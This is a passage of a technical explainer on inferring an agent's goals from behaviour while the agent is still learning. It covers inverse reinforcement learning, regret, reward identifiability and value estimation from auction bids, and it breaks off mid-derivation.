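# Inferring an agent's goals from behaviour while it is still learning

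## The problem and the terms it uses

Goal inference is the task of working out what an agent wants from a record of what it does. Economists study a version of it called revealed preference, and computer scientists call it inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). IRL tries to recover a reward function, which gives each action a number for how good it is by the agent's own standards. Most methods in both fields assume that the agent already knows how to get what it wants, apart from occasional mistakes. But people, firms and computer programs often act while they are still finding out what works, so some of their actions reflect what they prefer and others are experiments.

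A new subscriber to a film service does not yet know which genres they like. In the first weeks they try a horror film, two comedies and a documentary before settling on thrillers. A service that treats every viewing as evidence of what the subscriber likes will infer broad tastes, although most of the early choices were trials. This example follows one in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, May 2026), the Berkeley paper that formalises the problem.

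An agent's early choices affect what it learns and chooses later, so a long record does not average them away as it would random noise. Yao, Li and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations*. A subscriber who happens to start with a bad thriller lowers their opinion of thrillers, declines the next one, and so never gathers the evidence that would correct the opinion. The record then shows them steadily refusing the genre they would have liked most.

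In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) paired a human who repeatedly proposes one of several options with a robot that makes the final choice. The robot sees the proposals but never the rewards. They proved that if the human knows how good each option is and errs only at random, a robot that always picks the human's most frequent proposal makes only finitely many mistakes on average. If the human is a greedy learner, who proposes whichever option has given the best rewards so far, the same robot can leave the pair permanently stuck on an inferior option, and the chance of this does not vanish over time.

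The observer also sees less than the learner does. A platform can record whether a subscriber accepted or skipped a title, but seldom how much they enjoyed it. *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) models a user who accepts any recommendation unless some other item is clearly better on the evidence so far. An early acceptance therefore means little more than that the user has not yet ruled the item out. As a result, the number of recommendations the system needs to find the best item with error probability δ grows as 1/δ, whereas it would grow only as log(1/δ) if the system could observe enjoyment directly. Cutting the error probability from one in ten to one in a thousand multiplies 1/δ by 100 and log(1/δ) by 3.

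### The formal set-up

The problem involves two parties, a learner and an observer. The learner acts over T rounds and receives a reward after each action. The observer sees the actions but not the rewards, and must estimate the reward function that produced them.

In each round the learner is in some state s, for instance a Friday evening after two episodes of a series, and chooses an action a. The reward function R(s, a) gives the reward for that action in that state. The probability of each possible next state also depends on s and a. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. In the standard IRL problem, as Skalse and Abate (2024) describe it in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the observer sees one fixed policy, but a learner's policy changes from round to round.

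Reward is immediate, and a sensible agent also looks ahead. The action-value function Q*(s, a) captures this. It is the reward the agent can expect in total if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on:

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state, E is the average over the states that might follow, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. Watching the slow first episode of a good series has a low reward but a high action value, because it leads to better episodes. When there is only one state, the look-ahead term is the same for every action, so the reward and action-value functions rank the actions identically. This simpler case is called the multi-armed bandit, after a gambler facing a row of slot machines. Chan and colleagues call the observer's task in this case the inverse bandit problem.

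To get from values to behaviour the observer needs a model of choice. A common one is the Boltzmann rule:

π(a|s) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ over b of exp(β Q*(s, b))

A Boltzmann-rational agent takes every action sometimes and better actions more often. The constant β sets how strongly it favours the better ones. Suppose a thriller is worth 1 to the subscriber, a comedy 0.8 and a horror film 0. With β = 0, the subscriber is equally likely to pick any of the three. With β = 1, the subscriber picks the thriller 46 per cent of the time, the comedy 37 per cent and the horror film 17 per cent. With β = 5, the figures are 73, 27 and about 0.5 per cent.

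The Boltzmann rule alone does not model learning, because it assumes that the agent knows every true action value, Q*, exactly and errs in a regular way when acting on them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore replace Q* with the learner's current estimate and assume that this estimate converges to Q*.

### Regret

Another way to describe a learner leaves its method open and looks only at how well it has done. Regret is how much more per round the best single fixed action would have earned, in hindsight, than the agent earned. If action a pays u_t(a) in round t, and the learner chose a_t, then

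Regret = (1/T) · [ max over a of Σ u_t(a) − Σ u_t(a_t) ]

where both sums run over the T rounds. (Some authors leave out the division by T and work with the total.) A no-regret learner is one whose per-round regret shrinks towards zero as the rounds accumulate. The payoffs may change from round to round, since no two thrillers are equally good and, in an auction, rivals change their bids. Four evenings with two genres might go like this:

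| Round | Thriller pays | Comedy pays | Learner picks | Learner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | comedy | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | thriller | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | comedy | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | thriller | 1 |

Thrillers every night would have earned 3, and comedies every night would have earned 2. The learner earned 1, so its regret is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5 per round.

*Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria* shows why the best possible sequence of choices, which here would have earned 4, is useless as a standard for measuring regret. In each round, the environment can reward only the action that the learner is least likely to take. With ten actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, any learner's expected regret against the best sequence is then at least 0.9 per round, however long it learns.

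Swap regret is stricter than ordinary regret but doesn't go that far. It also counts what the learner would have gained by replacing each action with another every time it played that action. Blum and Mansour give the example of an investor who is told that every time they bought IBM, they should have bought Microsoft. In the table, replacing every comedy with a thriller would have gained 2, and replacing every thriller with a comedy would have gained 1, so swap regret is 3/4 = 0.75. The two measures differ only because the payoffs change from night to night. If each genre had the same payoff every night, the best replacement would be the same for every action, and swap regret would equal regret.

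One reason to suppose that a real agent has low regret is that the assumption is weak. In *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, Hartline (2026) treats it as a lower bound on rationality, because an agent that always responds optimally has no regret, and so do many less capable agents. Economists usually assume a Nash equilibrium instead, in which every player's strategy is a best reply to the others'. Under standard assumptions about computational difficulty, no algorithm can find such an equilibrium in reasonable time for every two-player game, and Hartline argues that individuals cannot be expected to find one either.

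Low regret, by contrast, is easy to reach. The best-known method is exponential weights, which needs no knowledge of where the payoffs come from:

1. Give each of the k actions a weight of 1.
2. In each round, choose an action with probability proportional to its weight.
3. After the round, multiply the weight of every action by (1 + ε)^(u/h), where u is what the action paid or would have paid, h is the largest possible payoff, and ε is a learning rate.

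This rule has the same form as the Boltzmann rule, but uses accumulated past payoffs in place of Q*. With ε = 1, an action's weight doubles whenever it gives the maximum payoff. On the four evenings in the table, this version would have earned 2⅓ on average, a regret of one sixth.

The general guarantee comes from balancing two losses. A high ε makes the method overreact to chance, which costs up to εhT over the whole run. A low ε makes it slow to find the good actions, which costs up to (h/ε) ln k. The two are equal at ε = √((ln k)/T), and dividing their sum by T gives

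expected regret ≤ 2h √((ln k)/T)

For 10 actions, 10,000 rounds and payoffs up to 1, the bound is about 0.03. Four times as many rounds would halve it. No method can improve much on this rate. Blum and Mansour show that when a fair coin decides which of two actions pays, any algorithm's total regret grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of rounds.

Exponential weights requires the learner to see the payoffs the other actions would have given. A bidder can sometimes work these out after an auction, but a film viewer cannot know how good the unwatched film was. Learners who see only the payoff of the action they chose must use some rounds to explore, and their guarantees are weaker. Hartline quotes a bound of 2.63h √((k ln k)/T) for a variant of exponential weights designed for this setting, or about 0.13 for the same figures.

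Both methods also randomise their choices. They have to, because against any deterministic rule the environment can give no reward for the action the rule is about to select and the maximum reward for all the others. Some of the randomness in a good learner's choices may therefore come from its method rather than from indifference or error.

All of these guarantees are for algorithms. They make low regret a reasonable guess for bidding software and a somewhat less certain one for a person, but they do not replace measurement in either case.

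### What the observer wants to know

The difficulty of the inference depends on what the observer intends to use the answer for. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define a separate measure of error for each of three targets. The example of the subscriber with rewards of 1 for thrillers, 0.8 for comedies and 0 for horror films shows how much these targets differ.

The easiest target is the agent's best action. An estimate is good enough for this if acting on it would lose little reward by the agent's own standards. Suppose the observer estimates a reward of 1 for thrillers and 0 for the other two genres. The estimate is badly wrong about comedies, but a service with one slot to fill will still recommend a thriller and lose no reward.

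A service that wants to forecast viewing needs the probability of every action. The same estimate fails for this purpose, because with β = 5 it implies that the subscriber watches a comedy on fewer than one evening in a hundred, while the actual figure is 27 in a hundred. The error here is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

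Recovering the reward function is harder still. Estimates of 11, 10.8 and 10 predict every choice correctly even though each is off by 10, because the Boltzmann rule depends only on the differences between values. Observers usually resolve this ambiguity by convention, for example by fixing the sum of the rewards. Other ambiguities are more serious. Skalse and Abate note that a reward function that misrepresents an agent's intentions can be good enough for imitating the agent, but not for understanding its motives. Nor is it good enough for predicting what the agent would do in a new environment, where the old best action may not be available.

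Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, propose a further target for inference, the learner's current beliefs about the rewards. Three weeks in, the subscriber may believe that horror films are better than comedies, and this belief drives the next choice whether or not it is true. Petriconi and colleagues argue that, without additional information, such beliefs are the only reward-related quantities that a learner's actions can reveal. The opportunity to infer them is also brief, because once the learner has concentrated on one action, many different beliefs about the others produce almost the same behaviour.

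### Five positions

Researchers disagree about what an observer may assume to reach any of these targets. The standard approach in IRL assumes that the agent is a nearly optimal expert whose actions are good choices with some noise. Econometricians who study online auctions have assumed only that a bidder's regret is low, and they look for the rationalizable set, which contains every pair of a value and a regret level that fits the bids. Others model the learning rule, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) does, and infer the reward function from how the agent's behaviour changes as it improves. A more active observer changes the agents' incentives and watches how they respond. Sceptics deny that behaviour alone is enough, and they can point to a 2018 theorem by Armstrong and Mindermann. As Skalse and Abate summarise it, an observer who must learn both an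 agent's goals and its way of pursuing them from the same record, and who prefers simple explanations, will always face degenerate answers.

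## Treating the agent as a nearly optimal expert

IRL usually assumes that the agent is nearly optimal, which is often reasonable. For example, a commuter who has driven the same roads for ten years knows which route they prefer. Demonstrations are also often easier to get than explanations. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that people are much more comfortable showing what they believe to be the right behaviour than describing their aims. If the demonstrator is an expert, the observer can ignore how they came to act that way. Every action is direct evidence about the reward function, because it must be at least about as good as the alternatives.

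### Optimality as a set of inequalities

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. Suppose that rewards depend only on the state, and call the expert's action in each state a₁. The derivation, which Oh, in the lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, bases on the definition of an optimal policy, runs as follows:

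1. Let V(s) be the total discounted reward that the expert can expect from state s onwards. It consists of the reward now plus the discounted value of the next state, so V = R + γP₁V, where the matrix P₁ holds the probabilities of moving between states under a₁. Solving for V gives V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix.
2. The current reward is the same whatever the agent does. So a₁ is optimal if it leads to states that are at least as good, on average, as those that any other action a leads to: P₁V ≥ P_aV.
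3. Substituting for V gives the condition on the rewards:

(P₁ − P_a)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

The observer knows everything in this condition except R, and R enters linearly, so linear programming can find solutions quickly. But a reward of zero everywhere always satisfies the condition. Ng and Russell therefore choose the reward function that maximises the gap between the best and second-best actions. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, object that this requires a good estimate of the expert's policy even in states the expert seldom visits, and that in some problems two actions tie, so there is no gap to maximise.

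The inequalities also do not allow for mistakes. If a driver takes one wrong turn, the observer has to conclude that the turn was exactly as good as the right one.

### Allowing for mistakes

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the inequalities with probabilities. Their expert follows the Boltzmann rule, so the likelihood of a record of states s_i and actions a_i is

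P(record | R) = Π over i of [ exp(β Q*(s_i, a_i)) / Σ over b of exp(β Q*(s_i, b)) ]

The constant β now represents the observer's confidence that the expert picks good actions. Multiplying this likelihood by a prior P(R), the plausibility of each reward function beforehand, gives a posterior distribution over reward functions. One wrong turn lowers the probability of the true reward function without ruling it out. Ng and Russell's older algorithm is a special case. If the observer knows the optimal policy completely and uses a Laplace prior, which favours rewards near zero, the most probable reward function is the one their algorithm returns.

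Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on random problems with between 10 and 1,000 states. One simulated expert had learned a slightly suboptimal policy by trial and error, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. For both, the Bayesian estimates were substantially closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm. The approach can therefore tolerate an imperfect agent, at least one whose behaviour is no longer changing.

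Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assign probabilities to whole courses of action instead of single choices. When each action has a certain outcome, the likelihood of a trajectory τ is

P(τ | R) = exp(Σ over t of R(s_t, a_t)) / Z

where Z is the sum of the same exponential over all possible trajectories. A route worth 1 more than another is then e ≈ 2.7 times as likely. The name comes from the justification for the formula. Many distributions over routes would match the drivers' average use of, say, motorways and left turns, and this one is the most random of them, so it adds the least to what the data show.

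A later version, maximum causal entropy, handles actions with uncertain outcomes. It keeps the Boltzmann rule but replaces Q* with a "soft" action value:

Q_soft(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[ (1/β) log Σ over b of exp(β Q_soft(s′, b)) ]

The logarithm replaces the maximum in the definition of Q*. An agent that follows this rule maximises its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random. The Bayesian and maximum-entropy likelihoods are the same in a bandit problem, which has only one state.

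Random choices of this kind are not necessarily mistakes. Since Rust (1987), economists have derived the same formula by assuming a fully rational agent whose rewards vary randomly from one occasion to the next.

Ziebart and colleagues developed their maximum-entropy method for real driving data, which they call inherently noisy and imperfect. According to lecture slides from the University of Toronto, the routes it predicted matched 79 per cent of the drivers' actual routes on average, compared with 77 per cent for a Bayesian model and 72 per cent for a simple model based on expected travel time. The gain over the simple model is modest, but it shows that an observer can infer useful preferences from imperfect experts.

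### What even a perfect expert leaves open

Even watching a flawless expert forever would not narrow the possibilities to a single reward function. A constant reward makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour. Adding the same constant to every reward also leaves the optimal policies unchanged if all courses of action last equally long.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which policy is best. It does change how often a Boltzmann-rational agent makes mistakes, but doubling the rewards has the same effect as doubling β. An observer who does not know β can therefore recover only the product of β and the rewards. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis estimate both by giving each a prior, but how the product is divided between them then depends on the priors, not the data.

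Potential-based shaping is harder to spot. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, with zero for states where the task ends, and replace the reward for moving from s to s′ with

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For example, suppose there are three states: the home screen, the middle of a series, and the end of the evening. From the home screen, the subscriber can watch either a film, which ends the evening, or the slow first episode of a series. After that episode, they can watch the excellent second one or switch off. Let γ = 0.5, and let Φ be 4 in the middle of the series and 0 elsewhere.

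| State | Action | Original reward | Shaped reward | Original action value | Shaped action value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home screen | Film | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Home screen | First episode | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Mid-series | Second episode | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Mid-series | Switch off | 0 | −4 | 0 | −4 |

The best policy under either set of rewards is to start the series and then watch the second episode, but the motives differ. Under the original rewards, the subscriber puts up with the first episode for the sake of the second, whereas under the shaped rewards they enjoy the first episode and get nothing from the second, though they would hate to switch off. Shaping lowers every action value in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the differences between actions don't change. A Boltzmann-rational subscriber would therefore make each choice with the same probability under both sets of rewards,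 and their mistakes would not help the observer tell the two apart.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show exactly how much freedom remains for an expert who follows the maximum-causal-entropy rule. Pick any number v(s) for each state. Then exactly one reward function produces both the observed policy and those numbers as the values of the states:

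R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ · E[v(s′)]

Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must sum to one. That leaves n numbers free, one for each state.

### A second environment

The freedom exists because the observer cannot tell immediate reward from the prospect of later reward. Changing the later rewards can separate the two. Suppose the service cancels the series after its first episode, so that both choices on the home screen end the evening. A subscriber with the original rewards will now choose the film, which is worth 2 to the episode's 1, while one with the shaped rewards will still choose the episode, which is worth 3 to the film's 2. Observing a more impatient subscriber with the same tastes would also show which rewards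 are the right ones. With γ = 0.1, the first episode has an action value of 1.4 under the original rewards and 3 under the shaped ones, while the film stays at 2.

Cao and colleagues prove the general result that if the observer sees the policies of two experts who share a reward function but have different discount factors or transition probabilities, the rewards are identifiable up to an added constant. The two environments must differ enough that, apart from constants, no shaping in one alters the rewards in the same way as any shaping in the other. Slightly different environments may meet this condition, but small errors in the estimated policies can then cause large errors in the inferred rewards. The proof also assumes that both agents have mastered their environments, but a subscriber whose favourite series has just disappeared may have to start experimenting again.

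### Which ambiguities matter

Whether the observer needs a second environment depends on what the inferred reward will be used for. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) treat a source of data as good enough for a purpose if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same answer for that purpose. A service looking for the best policy for the subscriber in the same environment can ignore shaping, since any of the shaped reward functions will lead to that policy.

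Perfectly optimal behaviour is much less informative than Boltzmann-rational behaviour by this criterion. If the subscriber always chooses a thriller, the observer cannot tell whether the subscriber prefers comedies to horror films. If the subscriber sometimes chooses each genre, the observer can infer from the frequencies how they rank the genres and how large the gaps between them are. These mistakes are useful only if they follow the assumed formula, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes in human demonstrations rarely do.

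Using the rewards in a new environment is riskier. Rewards may depend on what happens after an action, and behaviour then reveals only the average over the possible outcomes. Suppose a "surprise me" button plays a thriller or a horror film with equal probability. Rewards of 1 for the thriller and 0 for the horror film average 0.5, and so do rewards of −9 and 10. If the service changes the odds to 60:40 in favour of thrillers, the first pair averages 0.6 and the second −1.4. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever the transition probabilities change, a reward function that fits the old behaviour perfectly can imply any average reward. The result does not apply if rewards depend only on the state and action, as they do in the rest of this section. Shaping can still mislead the observer in that case, as in the example of the cancelled series.

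### Reporting every reward that fits

Instead of choosing one reward function, an observer can report the whole feasible reward set, which contains every reward function that would make the expert's policy optimal. Metelli and colleagues study tasks with a fixed number of steps, H, and rewards between −1 and 1. Every member of the set has the form

R_h(s, a) = V_h(s) − E[V_{h+1}(s′)] − A_h(s, a) · 1[the expert never plays a in s]

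where h is the current step, V is any set of numbers for the states at each step, and the last factor is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. V represents the same freedom as v in the result of Cao and colleagues. A is a penalty, zero or more, for each action the expert avoids.

Metelli and colleagues also prove how much data an observer needs to estimate the set. For S states, K actions, an error of at most ε and a failure probability of at most δ, the number of samples must grow at least as fast as

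H³SK (log(1/δ) + S) / ε²

Sampling every state and action equally often comes close to this minimum. Halving the error takes four times as much data, and doubling the length of the task takes eight times as much. These figures assume that the observer can ask what the expert would do in any state. According to *Reward Compatibility* (2025), an observer with only a fixed record of the expert's behaviour can at best learn a smaller set inside the feasible set and a larger one around it.

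An observer who needs a single reward function can still pick one from the set at the end. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose choosing the set's centre.

### Demonstrators who are not optimal

In this form the method still needs an optimal expert. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) keeps that expert and adds weaker demonstrators, whose behaviour can shrink the feasible set considerably. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) does not require an optimal expert.

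They describe each demonstrator k by its occupancy d_k, the share of time it spends on each combination of state and action, with later steps counting for less. The demonstrator's average reward under a reward function r is then r·d_k, the sum of each reward multiplied by its share. The observer declares an upper limit ε_k on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible average, and keeps every reward function that satisfies

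(max over d of r·d) − r·d_k ≤ ε_k for every demonstrator k

Rewards must be non-negative and sum to 1, since otherwise shrinking them all would satisfy any limit. A new demonstrator can only remove reward functions from the set. The crucial assumption is that the limits are true, since false limits could exclude the reward functions the observer is looking for.

Kim and colleagues measure success by how far the truly optimal policy could fall short under any reward function left in the set. If a weighted average of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally, and their limits are small, the answer is not far. This is useful when the demonstrators are good. Their main theorem also covers cases where none of them is. It uses the limits to eliminate any reward function under which the truly optimal policy falls short by more than some amount δ:

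1. Find a correct reward function under which some demonstrator's shortfall is within δ of its limit, so at least ε_k − δ.
2. Check that the optimal policy's lead over that demonstrator is larger under the wrong reward function than under the correct one. The lead is then more than ε_k − δ.
3. Under the wrong reward function the optimal policy itself falls short by more than δ. Adding the two amounts puts the demonstrator's shortfall above ε_k, so the wrong reward function is not in the set.

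If the observer can do this for every such wrong reward function, the optimal policy falls short by at most δ under every reward function in the set.

In one experiment, demonstrators crossed a grid of 400 squares with 20 portals, and each knew how to use only one portal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the optimal policy's shortfall under the inferred rewards fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum-entropy method, the shortfall fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method fits the pooled behaviour of demonstrators who are all mostly wrong.

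The largest practical difficulty is that someone has to supply the limits. Kim and colleagues suggest treating unknown limits as settings to tune, starting loose and tightening them gradually, and they say a more principled method has yet to be found. Loose limits rule out few reward functions, and the main theorem needs nearly exact limits. Adding demonstrators also never rules out a constant reward function, because every demonstrator is optimal under it. To avoid choosing a constant function, Kim and colleagues select the reward function that gives the demonstrators the greatest advantage over a baseline policy. The observer must already believe that the baseline is worse than the demonstrators.

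### When the supposed expert is still learning

Ramachandran and Amir assume that the expert is not exploring and that its policy does not change with time or experience. A learner violates both assumptions. The expert may have learned its policy earlier, but it must have finished learning before the record of its behaviour begins.

Suppose that it is not. An agent chooses between two actions with true rewards of 1 and 0, and β = 1. Once trained, it picks the better action e/(e + 1) = 73.1 per cent of the time. If it chose at random for the first 50 of 100 rounds, the expected share over the whole record is (50 + 73.1)/2 = 61.6 per cent. An observer who takes the record for an expert's infers a reward gap of

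ln(0.616/0.384) = 0.47

instead of 1. Watching for longer helps if the learning ends early. With 50 random rounds out of 1,000, the estimate would be 0.94. But if learning takes up half the record however long it is, more data only make the observer more confident in the wrong answer. At 100 rounds the standard error is about 0.21, and at 10,000 rounds it is about 0.02, with the estimate still at 0.47. Discarding the early rounds would solve the problem, provided the observer knew when the learning stopped.

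An observer can attribute the small gap to a low β when there are two actions, but not when there are three. The subscriber with rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0 and β = 5 eventually chooses thrillers, comedies and horror films 73, 27 and 0.5 per cent of the time. If half the record consists of random choices, the pooled shares are 53, 30 and 17 per cent. An observer who assumes β = 5 then infers a gap of 0.11 between thrillers and comedies instead of 0.2, and a gap of 0.11 between comedies and horror films instead of 0.8. Changing β scales both gaps by the same factor, so no value of β can make the second gap four times the first. The Boltzmann rule assumes that mistakes become rarer as the loss of reward grows, but a beginner who has never seen a horror film does not yet know how much reward is lost by choosing one.

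The inferred order of the genres is correct here only because the subscriber explored evenly. If a bad first thriller had put them off the genre for good, every method in this section would have inferred that they disliked thrillers.

An observer who infers a feasible reward set can also be misled. In the original version, the set depends only on which actions the expert ever plays, not how often, because an optimal expert plays only optimal actions. The agent with two actions has tried both, so the set contains only reward functions that make them equally good, which excludes the true one.

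The version by Kim and colleagues can include the true rewards, but it then also includes many reward functions that rank the two actions the wrong way round. If the 100 rounds are treated as coming from a single demonstrator who chooses the better action 61.6 per cent of the time, the demonstrator's true shortfall is 0.384. This is also the agent's regret per round, because the payoffs never change. If the observer sets the allowed shortfall at exactly 0.384, the set contains every reward function that gives the better action a reward between 0.19 and 1 and the other action 1 minus that reward.

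## Assuming only low regret: the set of values that fit a bidder's record

Auctions are a good place to infer goals from behaviour because bidders express what they want in money. A bidder's value is the most they would pay for one unit of what is on sale, such as one click on an advertisement, but in many auctions a sensible bidder offers less than that. To infer values from bids, economists have usually assumed that the bidders are in a Nash equilibrium and have already found their best bids.

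### Values from equilibrium bids

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. If W(b) is the probability that a bid of b wins, a bidder with value v can expect to gain (v − b)·W(b). Raising the bid makes winning more likely but less profitable. At the best bid the two effects cancel out, which gives

v = b + W(b)/W′(b)

where W′(b) is the rate at which the probability of winning rises with the bid. The observer can estimate everything on the right-hand side from the record of bids. Suppose there is one rival, whose bids are spread evenly between 0 and 50 cents. Then v = 2b, and a bidder who offers 30 cents must have a value of 60 cents. Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong (2000), in *Optimal Nonparametric Estimation of First-price Auctions*, showed that when values are private and independent, the bids and the number of bidders identify the whole distribution of values,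 whatever its shape.

Athey and Nekipelov (2011), in *A Structural Model of Sponsored Search Advertising Auctions*, applied the same idea to the advertisements beside search results. An advertiser who bids more gets more clicks but pays more for each. At the best bid, an extra click costs what it is worth to the advertiser, so the advertiser's value per click equals the marginal cost. Suppose q clicks per search cost q² dollars in total, so that the marginal cost is 2q dollars. If the advertiser settles at 0.4 clicks per search, a click must be worth 80 cents, although the advertiser pays only 40 cents per click on average. For the search phrases that Athey and Nekipelov studied, values were two to three times the price paid.

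This reasoning fails if the advertiser is still adjusting. Suppose the advertiser switches between a bid that brings 0.3 clicks per search and one that brings 0.5, while rivals' behaviour stays the same. The lower bid implies a value of 60 cents and the higher bid a value of 1 dollar, but the advertiser has only one value.

Such bidders are common. Hartline reports a good deal of evidence that the bids of regular participants in advertising auctions cycle and look like the output of algorithms. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, add that the equilibrium approach usually requires bidders to have correct beliefs about their rivals. That is a strong assumption in a market where advertisers start new campaigns every day and the platform keeps running experiments. There may also be several equilibria, which makes it harder to infer values from bids.

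### Bounds from two weak assumptions

One alternative is to assume less and accept a range of answers. Haile and Tamer (2003), in *Inference with an Incomplete Model of English Auctions*, did this for auctions in which bidders call out rising prices until only one remains. The standard model of these auctions has each bidder hold down a button while the price rises and let go when it reaches their value. Real bidders shout when they like, jump several steps at once, and sometimes never bid at all. Haile and Tamer assumed only that

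1. bidders do not bid more than they are willing to pay, and
2. bidders do not let a rival win at a price they are willing to beat.

Suppose a bidder in a timber auction stops at $50,000, a rival wins at $80,000, and the smallest permitted raise is $1,000. The first assumption implies that the losing bidder's value is at least $50,000. The second implies that it is at most $81,000, because otherwise they would have raised the bid again. Combining such limits over many auctions gives an upper and a lower bound on the distribution of values. If bidders behave exactly as in the button model, both bounds equal the true distribution. Haile and Tamer call their own model incomplete because it does not determine which bids a given set of values will produce.

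The second assumption is doubtful when auctions follow one another. Kim, Kim and Pal (2026), in *Partial Identification of the Valuation Distribution in Sequential English Auctions*, point out that a bidder may let a rival win because something else will be on sale soon. Suppose a used car sells for $10,000, with a smallest raise of $100. Under Haile and Tamer's assumptions, the car is worth at most $10,100 to any losing bidder. If the next car is worth 60 per cent as much to each bidder, one of them may have stopped in the hope of getting it cheaply. Even if the second car were free, stopping would make sense only if

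v − 10,100 ≤ 0.6v

so the upper limit on v rises to $25,250. In simulations of such sequences, Haile and Tamer's original bounds crossed, leaving no distribution that satisfied both.

Search advertising is an even longer sequence of auctions, and an advertiser cannot respond to a rival's bid before an auction ends. Both assumptions must also hold for every bid, so one mistake violates them. A condition suited to learners must allow some bad bids as long as the results are good on average.

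### The search auction

Nekipelov and colleagues proposed low regret as that condition. They applied it to the generalised second-price auction, which a search engine runs every time someone enters a query:

1. Each advertiser has a standing bid, the most they will pay for a click. The platform multiplies it by a score for that advertiser and ranks the advertisers by the result.
2. The probability of a click is the product of two numbers, one for the position on the page and one for the advertiser.
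3. An advertiser pays only if someone clicks. The price is the lowest bid that would have kept the advertiser in the same position, or the platform's minimum price if that is higher.

For example, an advertiser who bids $1.00 with a score of 0.8 ranks above one who bids $1.20 with a score of 0.5, because 1.00 × 0.8 = 0.8 is more than 1.20 × 0.5 = 0.6. The first advertiser pays 0.6/0.8 = 75 cents per click.

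Bidding one's true value is not always best, even though the winner pays less than they bid. Suppose the top position brings 10 clicks at 75 cents each and the second position brings 5 clicks at 20 cents each. An advertiser who values a click at $1 makes $2.50 in the top position and $4.00 in the second, so they should bid low enough to come second. Economists call this bid shading, and because of it an observer cannot assume that a bid equals the advertiser's value.

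If P is the probability of a click and C the expected payment, the advertiser's expected profit from one auction is

U = v·P − C

Advertisers cannot change their bids after every search, so Nekipelov and colleagues group the auctions into periods and use the averages for each period. They assume the value v stays the same throughout the record. The platform's data include everyone's bids, scores and click probabilities, and the minimum prices. The observer can then calculate how many clicks any other bid would have brought in each period and what those clicks would have cost.

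### The regret inequality

Let b_t be the advertiser's bid in period t, and P_t(b) and C_t(b) the click probability and expected payment that a bid of b would have produced in that period. The advertiser's regret is at most ε if, for every fixed alternative bid b′,

(1/T) Σ [v·P_t(b_t) − C_t(b_t)] ≥ (1/T) Σ [v·P_t(b′) − C_t(b′)] − ε

In other words, no single bid, repeated in every period, would have earned more than ε extra per auction. The comparison keeps the rivals' bids as they were. Now define the average changes in clicks and payments from switching to b′:

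ΔP(b′) = (1/T) Σ [P_t(b′) − P_t(b_t)]

ΔC(b′) = (1/T) Σ [C_t(b′) − C_t(b_t)]

Moving all the terms with v to one side turns the regret inequality into

v·ΔP(b′) ≤ ΔC(b′) + ε for every b′

The left-hand side is what the extra clicks would have been worth, and the right-hand side is what they would have cost plus the allowed regret. ΔP and ΔC come from the data, so only v and ε are unknown. The rationalizable set contains every pair (v, ε) that satisfies the inequality for all alternative bids.

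Hartline's review of the method subtracts in the opposite order, the observed result minus the alternative. The inequality then becomes v·Δx − Δp ≥ −r, where v is the value, x is clicks, p is payments and r is regret. The two versions are equivalent, but using the differences from one in the inequality from the other would turn the lower limits on the value into upper limits.

On a graph with v on one axis and ε on the other, each alternative bid defines a straight line and rules out the points on one side of it. The rationalizable set is the region that remains. It is convex, meaning that any point between two members is also a member. This is because any weighted average of two (v, ε) pairs that satisfy a linear inequality also satisfies it. The argument depends on profit being linear in v. In other games, as Nekipelov and colleagues note, the set need not be convex or easy to estimate.

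To find the values that fit a given level of regret, divide the inequality by ΔP(b′). Alternatives that would have brought more clicks have a positive ΔP and give upper limits. Alternatives that would have brought fewer have a negative ΔP, which reverses the inequality, and they give lower limits:

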